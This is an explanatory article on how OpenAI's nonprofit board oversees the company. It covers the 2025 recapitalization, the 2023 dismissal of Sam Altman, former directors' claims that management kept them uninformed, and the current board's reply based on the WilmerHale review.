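# What OpenAI's management tells its nonprofit board

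## How OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees the company

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has since become one of the most valuable businesses in the world, but a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The foundation's directors choose the directors of the business, can replace them, and can stop the release of an AI model they consider unsafe.

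Ten of the Foundation's eleven directors are outside directors, meaning they are neither employees nor managers of the company. Most of them have other jobs. The company had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organization chart by Palazzolo (2026) for the news site The Information. The directors learn about those employees' work largely from the company's managers, whom they also have to supervise. Since November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, people have disputed whether the directors learn enough to exercise real control.

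### The structure before and after October 2025

For its first few years, OpenAI was only a nonprofit. AI research needed more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take in investors. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft pledged $1 billion at around the same time.

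Several legal entities stood between the nonprofit and the business. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit, while a holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors. Despite these layers, Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring plans, described the nonprofit as having "full management control" over the operating company.

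Unlike an ordinary board, which answers to shareholders, OpenAI's nonprofit board answered only to itself. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article of November 2023, the directors represented the interests of "humanity" and not those of the financial backers, they decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI, and a majority of them could add or remove members. This structure was meant to let the board resist investors who wanted a quick profit. A less noticed drawback was that no investor could ask awkward questions and vote out directors who could not answer them, as large shareholders do in an ordinary company.

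In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement, after about a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring, known as the recapitalization, turned the for-profit into OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its stockholders. OpenAI, Inc. became the OpenAI Foundation.

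The caps on returns disappeared, and everyone with a stake now holds ordinary stock. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation is therefore a minority owner. Its control comes from special voting rights, under which it alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them at any time, though Not For Private Gain notes that its right to remove them is not exclusive. The two states' conditions for the deal also include safety powers and rights to information.

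The Foundation and the PBC now have separate boards, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the PBC board's meetings as observers, who receive the papers but have no vote. OpenAI says the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap also helps information reach the Foundation, because nine of its directors learn whatever the PBC's board learns. But directors who have accepted a management report on the PBC's board are unlikely to look at it afresh as directors of the Foundation.

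The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed risky models before release. It was not a board of directors, but it often comes up in disputes about what the directors knew. Former directors say they learned of lapses in safety review only after they had happened.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Kolter, oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

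### Who has sat on the board

OpenAI has often changed its directors without much publicity. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after Altman's dismissal, reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. It lists nine directors at the start of 2023 and six by that November, because three left and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January over possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July to run for president. The later rows of the table come from announcements by OpenAI (2024) and the OpenAI Foundation.

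| Date | Insiders | Outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 (nine) | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner, Shivon Zilis |
| November 2023, before the dismissal (six) | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| March 2024 (seven) | Altman | D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor |
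| December 2026 (eleven) | Altman | On both boards: D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor, David Vélez, Robin Vince. On the Foundation board only: Paul Christiano, Zico Kolter |

In November 2023 half the directors worked at the company every day. Brockman was its president and Sutskever its chief scientist, and neither needed a management report to know what the research teams were doing. Today Altman is the only director with such first-hand knowledge. This change has made the board much more independent of management, but it also means the board relies more on what management sends it.

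The outside directors are busy with other work. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs an AI start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, has founded an institute at Vanderbilt University, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Vélez is chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chief executive of the custody bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported their appointments in July 2026.

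Christiano joined in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and he now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

At least in 2023, outside directors were not paid for their board work. The nonprofit's tax return for that year, which ProPublica publishes, reports zero compensation for each of them.

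### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. It refused to give specific reasons. Microsoft promptly hired both men and, Newsday reported, offered jobs to all 770 OpenAI employees. Many of them signed an open letter demanding Altman's return, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who stayed on the board (Fortune, 2023). Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

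### What directors do, and what they may take on trust

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, judges that person's work and, if necessary, dismisses him or her. It also approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a new corporate structure. Managers handle everything else. Both the Foundation and its predecessor are Delaware corporations, and the state's *General Corporation Law* allows this division of labor by requiring that a company's affairs be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. This rule also applies to nonprofits without stockholders, unless their founding documents provide otherwise.

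Directors owe the company a duty of care, which in practice is mostly a duty to inform themselves before they decide. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, advises directors to ask what information they need to see, whether anyone advising them has a conflict of interest or lacks competence, and what process would suit the decision. If the directors followed a proper process, a court will apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were acting in the company's interest, and it does not second-guess a decision that had a rational business purpose. A plaintiff can try to rebut the presumption.

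Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute largely determines how far directors have to go in informing themselves. A director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on information, opinions and reports from its officers, its employees or a committee of the board. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts who were chosen with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence.

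Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law does not require directors to check the information they rely on. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) contrasts this with Australian law, under which directors who rely on an expert's report must also make their own inquiry. The reason for the Delaware rule is that directors "can't be expected to verify every detail presented to them", as a legal casebook, H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), puts it, and few people would join a board if they were personally liable for every error in a report.

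Good faith does not protect directors who trust management blindly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based largely on a short talk by the chief executive. Neither he nor the directors had read the agreement. Directors have a separate duty of oversight, which concerns the systems that bring warnings to the board.

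Under these rules, the board's oversight depends on the quality of management's reports. Suppose OpenAI's managers report that a new model has passed its safety tests, but leave out one test that it failed. The directors read the report, ask sensible questions and let the release go ahead. They have met their duty of care and section 141(e) protects them, but they have approved a release they might have stopped if they had known about the failed test. Directors can therefore meet their legal duties while having very little control over the company, because the law does not ensure that management's reports are complete.

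### Three conditions of control

A board must do more than the law requires to have real control of a company. Real control depends on three conditions, and a board can meet one without meeting another.

Directors can delay or forbid a model's release only if they hear about it beforehand, and they can weigh its risks only if managers report any tests it failed. Their oversight therefore depends on what managers choose to tell them, how fully and how early.

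Directors also need to be able to find out what nobody has volunteered. A board that has only management's report cannot tell whether something is missing from it. Asking questions is of limited help, because people ask about what they already suspect. Management's report is one reporting channel, meaning a route by which facts reach directors, but it helps to have others that do not run through the chief executive. Directors might talk to staff in private, receive complaints from a hotline, read the test records themselves or hire an outsider to examine them. An information right, meaning a legal or contractual entitlement to receive or demand information, provides such a channel, but someone still has to use it.

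Finally, directors have to be able to judge what they are told, which takes expertise, time and usually staff to do some of the reading. A long technical report, even if complete and on time, is of little use to a director who cannot tell whether a failure it describes is serious, or who has one evening to read it. Kolter and Christiano have spent their careers in machine learning. Most of the other directors come from finance, law, medicine, the military or running other technology companies. Their experience helps with many of the board's decisions, but probably less with interpreting a new model's safety test.

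The remedy depends on which condition has failed. If a chief executive withholds information, a more candid one may solve the problem. If directors have no independent way to get information, even a candid chief executive leaves them dependent on candor they cannot confirm. More documents will not give a board the time or technical knowledge it lacks.

Former directors, chiefly Toner and McCauley, say that management did not tell the 2023 board what it needed to know, and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch and of lapses in safety review only afterwards. The current board describes the events of 2023 as a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, and says that better processes are now in place. Critics outside the company doubt that more candor from management or better processes would be enough. They argue that part-time directors without their own staff cannot know enough about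 a company like OpenAI to control it.

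## The former directors' view that management kept the board uninformed

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since 2018, and Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, since late 2021. Toner gave the fullest account of their view in May 2024, in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She and McCauley also published an article in The Economist that month. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, watched video of their sworn depositions in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission.

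Toner had given the same reason for the dismissal long before the trial. After leaving the board, she wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as Fortune (2023) reported that December, and she denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work. By then she had reason to defend the failed dismissal, but she clearly did not invent the complaint about oversight for Musk's lawsuit.

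### Why the board depended on candor

The former directors argue that OpenAI's structure gave the outside directors the legal power to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, but that they could use it sensibly only if managers told them what was going on. McCauley said much the same in her deposition, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit to the company".

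A board can manage with one main source of information if that source is reliable. If it is sometimes wrong, directors with nothing to compare it against cannot tell which reports are wrong, so they have to doubt all of them or trust all of them.

Toner says that for years Altman withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. No single incident was decisive, and she said Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for each one, such as that someone had misinterpreted him. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, took this to be why the directors waited so long to act. The four who voted to dismiss him eventually decided that they could not believe what he told them, which Toner called "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

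The board decided to fire Altman after conversations in October 2023 in which two senior executives told directors that they also did not trust him, and sent supporting screenshots and documents. Toner said the executives had not felt comfortable speaking earlier and later played down what they had told the board. The directors had no regular way of hearing from the people who knew most about how Altman managed the company.

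Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors that month to try to push her off the board. She had co-written a paper that described the safety practices of Anthropic, a competitor, more favorably than OpenAI's. The incident badly damaged the directors' trust in him, but it has little to do with what they knew about the company's work.

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about what a nonprofit's chief executive owes its board. He said the two have to work together to keep to the mission, and Business Insider quoted him as calling it "a big problem" when a chief executive withholds information from the board. The lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour. His testimony supports the standard that Toner and McCauley apply to Altman, but it does not help establish that Altman fell short of it, because Schizer took the lawyers' version of the facts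 as given.

Altman rejects the accusation. In court, Musk's lawyer named Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he disagreed with them. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the affair to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

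Bret Taylor, the chair of the current board, responded to Toner's interview in a written statement that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter, and that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to Altman's dismissal. Toner's complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. She had not said that product safety concerns led to the dismissal, so the review's finding does not rebut her complaint.

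### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the interview, adding that nobody had told the board in advance. According to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she repeated this under oath, testifying that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

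Reports of Toner's testimony give two versions of how she first heard about ChatGPT's release, and management did not tell her in either one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) matches The Verge's account. In Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, she heard because an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about the release. Both could be true if the employee's question and the screenshots reached her at about the same time.

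Three of the nine directors that November (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked at the company and knew about ChatGPT, so Toner can only mean the six outside directors when she says "the board". She claims that management told none of them.

Shivon Zilis, one of the six, backed Toner up at the trial. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch going ahead without the directors being told, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. The directors discussed it at a board meeting, according to AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, a copy of one of The Verge's updates.

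Zilis has obvious ties to Musk's side. She has four children with him and has worked at three of his companies. OpenAI's lawyer also showed that she recalled messages in court that she had not recalled in her deposition. But she left the board eight months before it dismissed Altman and took no part in the dismissal, so unlike Toner and McCauley, she had no decision of her own to justify. She considered Altman a friend and sent him a message of support when he was dismissed. Her account still agrees with Toner's and McCauley's on this point.

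OpenAI's defenders have mostly argued that ChatGPT's launch was too minor to report. Taylor and Larry Summers, then both directors, replied in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, but they did not say that anyone had told the outside directors about the launch. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. The Atlantic reported that people inside the company called it a "low-key research preview". *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post, also describes a fairly quiet launch and says ChatGPT became a huge hit over the following days and weeks.

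This is a good defense against the charge that Altman hid a momentous event from his board, because hardly anyone expected it to be momentous. Zilis spoke of "that whole massive thing", but it became massive only afterwards, and hindsight has probably made the directors remember the omission as worse than it was. Most boards do not approve individual products, let alone a new interface to an existing model.

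It is less convincing as a reason for telling the board nothing. GPT-3.5 had mainly been a tool for software developers until ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser talk to it. Unlike the directors of an ordinary software company, OpenAI's directors were there to judge whether its technology was reaching the public in a way that served the mission. Telling them would have taken one short email, which a reasonable management would probably have sent by the day of the launch.

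How serious the lapse was depends on what management usually told the directors. If they normally heard about releases in advance, leaving out ChatGPT looks deliberate. If they normally heard about budgets and strategy but very little about products, the fault was that management told them too little in general. Toner's remark that she was used to it suggests the second explanation. The launch is therefore poor evidence of a cover-up but better evidence for her wider complaint that the outside directors routinely knew little about what the company was doing.

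Advance notice would probably not have stopped the launch. The outside directors held six of the nine votes and could have insisted on a delay, but it is hard to see why they would have objected to what would have been described as a modest research preview of a model that developers had been using since March. They might have asked how OpenAI had tested it for use by the general public, what the company would do if people misused it, and when the board would hear how it was going. They might even have asked how competitors would react, which turned out to matter most because Google then hurried out its own chatbot. They could have asked all this without foreseeing ChatGPT's success, and doing so would have left them better prepared for it.

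### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In the winter of 2022, Microsoft launched a test in India of GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review such releases first, had not approved the test.

Most of what is publicly known about how the directors learned of the breach comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. The newspaper published an excerpt from her book about Altman in the spring of 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), a summary of the excerpt, Altman and Brockman sat through a six-hour board meeting after the breach without mentioning it. One of the outside directors then heard about it in a hallway conversation. Windows Central adds that an employee told the director.

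These summaries all draw on Hagey's account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, though she did base that account on dozens of interviews with insiders, as Futurism's *Trial by Fire* notes. Toner has since confirmed the central fact under oath. *Musk v. Altman*, Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report, says she testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version of the model without the DSB's approval. The accounts of the long meeting and the hallway conversation still depend on Hagey's sources.

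The India test is better evidence for the former directors' view than the ChatGPT launch is. Its importance was clear at the time because Microsoft had skipped a review that it and OpenAI had set up for risky models. Directors whose job includes safety need to know when that happens, whether or not any harm follows. Even if they had learned of it only afterward, they could have asked Microsoft for an explanation, found out whether the test was still running, and asked what would prevent a repeat.

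It is unclear how much Altman was to blame. Summarizing Hagey in *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Other summaries say only that Microsoft launched it. Much depends on whether Altman and Brockman already knew about the breach before the board meeting. If they knew, six hours of silence is very hard to excuse. If they did not, they were not hiding anything, but an employee knew something about OpenAI's most important partner that its two top managers did not, and management's reports were a weaker source of information than even a suspicious director would have assumed.

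### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, in 2021. Altman owned the fund, although its name suggests that OpenAI did. The fund was worth $175 million by the time his ownership became public, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting.

The outside directors learned of the problem by accident in the summer of 2023, when one of them overheard talk about the fund at a dinner party, according to TBPN Digest. The talk seems to have been about money. Futurism writes that the fund was allegedly not paying out to the investors who should have benefited. It took the directors months of asking questions to establish that Altman personally owned the fund. Zvi writes that Altman told them the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. He gave up control in April 2024, the month before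 Toner's interview, Fortune (2024) reported.

Toner said that Altman had meanwhile constantly presented himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company", and she objected to this more than to the arrangement itself. Altman testified at the trial that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. A person can legally own a fund without receiving any of its profits. If Altman owned the fund on those terms, he literally had no financial interest in it, and he may have sincerely believed he had no conflict to disclose. He should still have told the other directors, because it was their role to decide whether there was a conflict, and they could not do that without knowing who owned the fund. Ownership also gives control over which companies get money, regardless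 of who receives the profits.

Altman did properly disclose at least one other interest. OpenAI considered a large contract to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which both he and Brockman had invested. Zilis disliked the deal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", but she testified that the two men had told the board about their investments and had not voted on the deal. This is evidence that Altman did not routinely hide his outside interests. But the Helion contract was coming before the board for approval, so the question of conflicts was bound to come up. Nothing similar raised the question for the Startup Fund, and the directors went about two years without learning who owned it.

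### What Altman said about safety reviews

Toner's most serious accusation is that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She said the board therefore could not know how well those processes worked or what it ought to change. The other episodes mostly concern information that management did not share with the board.

She did not give examples in the interview, but Hagey later reported one. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one. A later dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the DSB's review at all was similar. In her deposition, Toner said more broadly that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of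 OpenAI's products.

Altman might have been honestly mistaken about the three enhancements. Chief executives often repeat what other people have told them, and the DSB was a new body with loose procedures. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But an honest mistake would have left the directors almost as badly off as a lie, because they would have believed that a safety body had approved three contested changes when it had approved only one.

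Toner caught this error because she asked to see the paperwork, so checking worked at least when a director knew what to check. The other episodes came to light by chance, through a post on Twitter, a remark in a hallway and talk at a dinner party. There may well have been others that the outside directors never heard about. Toner also said that she could not share all of her examples, which is a reason to treat the published episodes as a minimum. It would be unfair, though, to hold unpublished ones against Altman, who cannot answer them.

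Murati's testimony gives the accusation some support from inside management. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "a completely different thing". She said her concern was the chaos this caused, not safety. She was not an ally of the board that removed him, and she wanted him back after the dismissal because she thought the company might otherwise fall apart. She described a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, and a board that gets most of its information from someone with that habit will tend to hear good news.

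### From one board to all AI companies

Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that Altman's conduct had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", a line quoted in Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded from its failure that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must regulate AI companies.

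The four episodes do not support a conclusion that strong. They concern one chief executive, and the obvious remedies for a chief executive who does not keep his board informed are to replace him or to give the board other sources of information. It is also unclear whether profit caused the episodes. OpenAI's defenders say it released ChatGPT as research, and Altman said he owned the Startup Fund for tax reasons. Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation for the India test, which Microsoft ran on a model it wanted to put into its products, but one episode is weak evidence for a general rule.

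The case for blaming profit is stronger for what happened after the directors acted. Toner said that many employees accepted that the choice was between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares. Others were afraid of him or did not want to lose their team. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered jobs to Altman and the staff. The board had finally learned enough to use its greatest power, firing the CEO, but it had to reverse the decision within five days. More information would not have changed the employees' financial interests or Microsoft's, but if the directors had gathered better evidence earlier and been able to show it to the staff, they might have kept more people on their side.

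OpenAI was also probably not the best possible test of self-governance. Its directors had unusual formal powers, but Toner said they relied on the chief executive for most of what they knew and were still trying to set up better structures and processes in 2023. A company that gave its directors their own staff, regular access to employees and the records of every safety review would be a fairer test. OpenAI's failure shows that independence from shareholders is not enough if directors still depend on management for information.

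Outside regulators would face the same difficulty, because they too learn about AI companies largely from the companies. Toner seems to have recognized this, since the policies she favored most in the interview were those that would give governments more information about AI development. One example was a rule, then in force under an order by President Biden, that required developers of the most advanced models to report certain information about them to the government. She liked that the rule did not require anyone to get permission to build a model. It was meant to ensure that someone outside the company knew about the model. Because reporting was a legal duty, the government did not have to rely, as OpenAI's directors did, on a chief executive's willingness to share information.

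## The current board's view that trust failed and has been repaired

The directors who took over after November 2023 do not accept Toner and McCauley's account. They say the relationship between Altman and the old board broke down, and that OpenAI has since fixed the problem with more experienced directors, better procedures and a chief executive who keeps them informed. This view could be right even if Altman did not tell the old board everything, but it requires the trouble to have come mainly from how those particular people got on, because Altman is still chief executive and most of the other directors have changed.

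### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, three weeks after the dismissal, a special board committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The committee interviewed several leading firms before choosing WilmerHale partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to OpenAI (2023).

In three months, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the 2023 board, executives and the old board's advisers. Their main task was to examine the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. They also looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the 2023 board, and at others they came across. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings on March 8, 2024, and announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

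WilmerHale found that the 2023 board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. According to the summary, the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also criticized them for rushing the decision without a full inquiry, giving no warning to the people most affected and giving Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

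Some of the findings support the former directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of November 17, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described its decision and its reasons. The lawyers thus thought the directors had given their real reasons, although this does not establish that the accusation was true. The finding counts against the popular theory that the complaint about candor was a pretext and that the directors really wanted to slow the company down.

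OpenAI relied most on WilmerHale's finding that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can generally dismiss a chief executive who has done nothing wrong, and few kinds of conduct would oblige it to. WilmerHale's wording would therefore fit a chief executive who had been entirely open with his directors or one who had often left them uninformed.

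That is a reasonable defense of the decision to rehire him, but it is not a finding that the directors had known what they needed to know. OpenAI's summary does not mention the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft's test in India, the Startup Fund or the enhancements to GPT-4 that Altman said the DSB had approved.

The finding about safety has a similar limit. Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she was right, people at OpenAI could not rely on what Altman said about safety reviews, even if the directors dismissed him for broader reasons.

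### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

Apart from the summary, the public has little more than Taylor's remarks to reporters on a call that day. He described the affair as "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He also said that trust had broken down with Brockman, and that the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith. Neither point is in the written summary, so OpenAI evidently left out at least some conclusions that bear on who was to blame.

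As Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, the summary does not explain why trust broke down. This is its most important omission. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he is unreliable, or because they are too suspicious of him. If the old directors were too suspicious, replacing them may have solved the problem. But if Altman was unreliable, the new directors still have the problem, and getting on well with him might only make it harder to notice.

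WilmerHale may not have written a full report. News coverage refers to one, but OpenAI's announcement says only that the firm briefed the special committee several times. JD Journal had asked at the start whether the firm would produce anything in writing. If WilmerHale only gave briefings, directors who joined later may know about the findings mainly from Taylor and Summers.

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably answer some of this criticism by pointing to attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court and away from the public. JD Journal gives this as a reason boards often choose law firms for internal investigations. A client who publishes such communications generally loses the protection, sometimes for related material too. Musk had first sued OpenAI the week before the announcement, so publishing the full report would have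 given it to an opponent's lawyers.

Witnesses needed protection too. Employees had talked to the investigators about a chief executive who was by then their boss again, and some could probably have been identified from the details even without their names. Toner had said that executives were uncomfortable speaking up before the dismissal. If OpenAI had published what the witnesses told WilmerHale, its staff would have been even less willing to talk to directors the next time something went wrong.

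*An OA update*, a forum post from early 2024, complicates this defense. It reports hearing that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. If so, keeping the review private protected witnesses from the public but not necessarily from the company, and some may have held back. But this claim is secondhand, and the post also reports hearing that the review was narrowly limited to the firing, which does not match OpenAI's description of its scope.

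Privilege and the protection of witnesses are good reasons to withhold interview notes and names, but weaker reasons to say nothing about what caused the breakdown. OpenAI could have asked WilmerHale to write a longer account for publication, covering what the directors had been told about each disputed episode, without naming the witnesses. General Motors did something similar in 2014, when it released a redacted version of a law firm's report on its faulty ignition switches. A federal judge later allowed the company to keep the lawyers' interview notes private.

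The investigators' independence is also open to question. They worked for OpenAI and reported to two directors who owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman. On the other hand, their findings did not simply vindicate him, and D'Angelo was still on the board when Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and knew firsthand what the 2023 board had and had not been told. His agreement is some of the best evidence for the current board's view. Still, he may have agreed because he thought OpenAI would do better with Altman than without him, whatever he thought of Altman's candor.

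Before the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers objected to the secrecy of the law firm's review. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of wanting to show jurors a one-sided summary while limiting the other side's ability to examine the review's scope and independence. Musk runs a competitor and wanted Altman removed, but those interests don't make the objection weaker.

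Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to keep the review out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred defense witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge wanted to avoid a "mini-trial on the investigation itself", which would likely have followed if OpenAI had used the review to support its case. She did not criticize WilmerHale's work. The trial produced a good deal of sworn evidence about Altman's candor, but because of her ruling it did not test the main document that the current board cites in his defense.

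Readers of OpenAI's summary cannot check whether it is complete, so they are in much the same position as outside directors who have only a management report.

### Taylor and Summers's reply to the former directors

Taylor and Summers set out their case most fully in The Economist in May 2024, a few days after it published Toner and McCauley's article. They wrote that their first step after joining the board was to commission an outside review, and that Toner and McCauley had contributed to it. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers shared the former directors' view that AI needs effective regulation.

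They also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase that Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quoted. This directly answers the complaint that a board could not rely on him. The two had more reason than most directors to be on their guard, because they had just taken over a board that fell apart over this question. They also had the results of WilmerHale's interviews and document search, which gave them a better independent check on Altman than any earlier outside director had.

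Their impression is still weaker evidence than it seems. Directors can tell whether a chief executive answers their questions and returns their calls, but they cannot easily tell whether he has left something out. Before the 2023 board found out about the Startup Fund, its members might have called Altman forthcoming too. He also had strong reason to behave well in those six months, because lawyers were examining his conduct for half of that time and his place on the board depended on the result.

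The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepted that some of the article was true but doubted that Taylor and Summers had written it in good faith. There is little evidence of bad faith, and they may have believed what they wrote, since it matched their own experience of Altman. A more useful criticism is that they answered a claim about the years before November 2023 with their experience of the months after it. Altman could have been unreliable with the old board and open with the new one.

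### The case that directors are now better informed

The current board's supporters can accept that Altman treated the two boards differently, and doing so probably strengthens their argument. A chief executive is more likely to bring bad news to directors who will help him deal with it than to those who might use it against him. Relations between Altman and several of his directors had deteriorated by the autumn of 2023. If he told them little because he distrusted them, a board he trusts should hear more.

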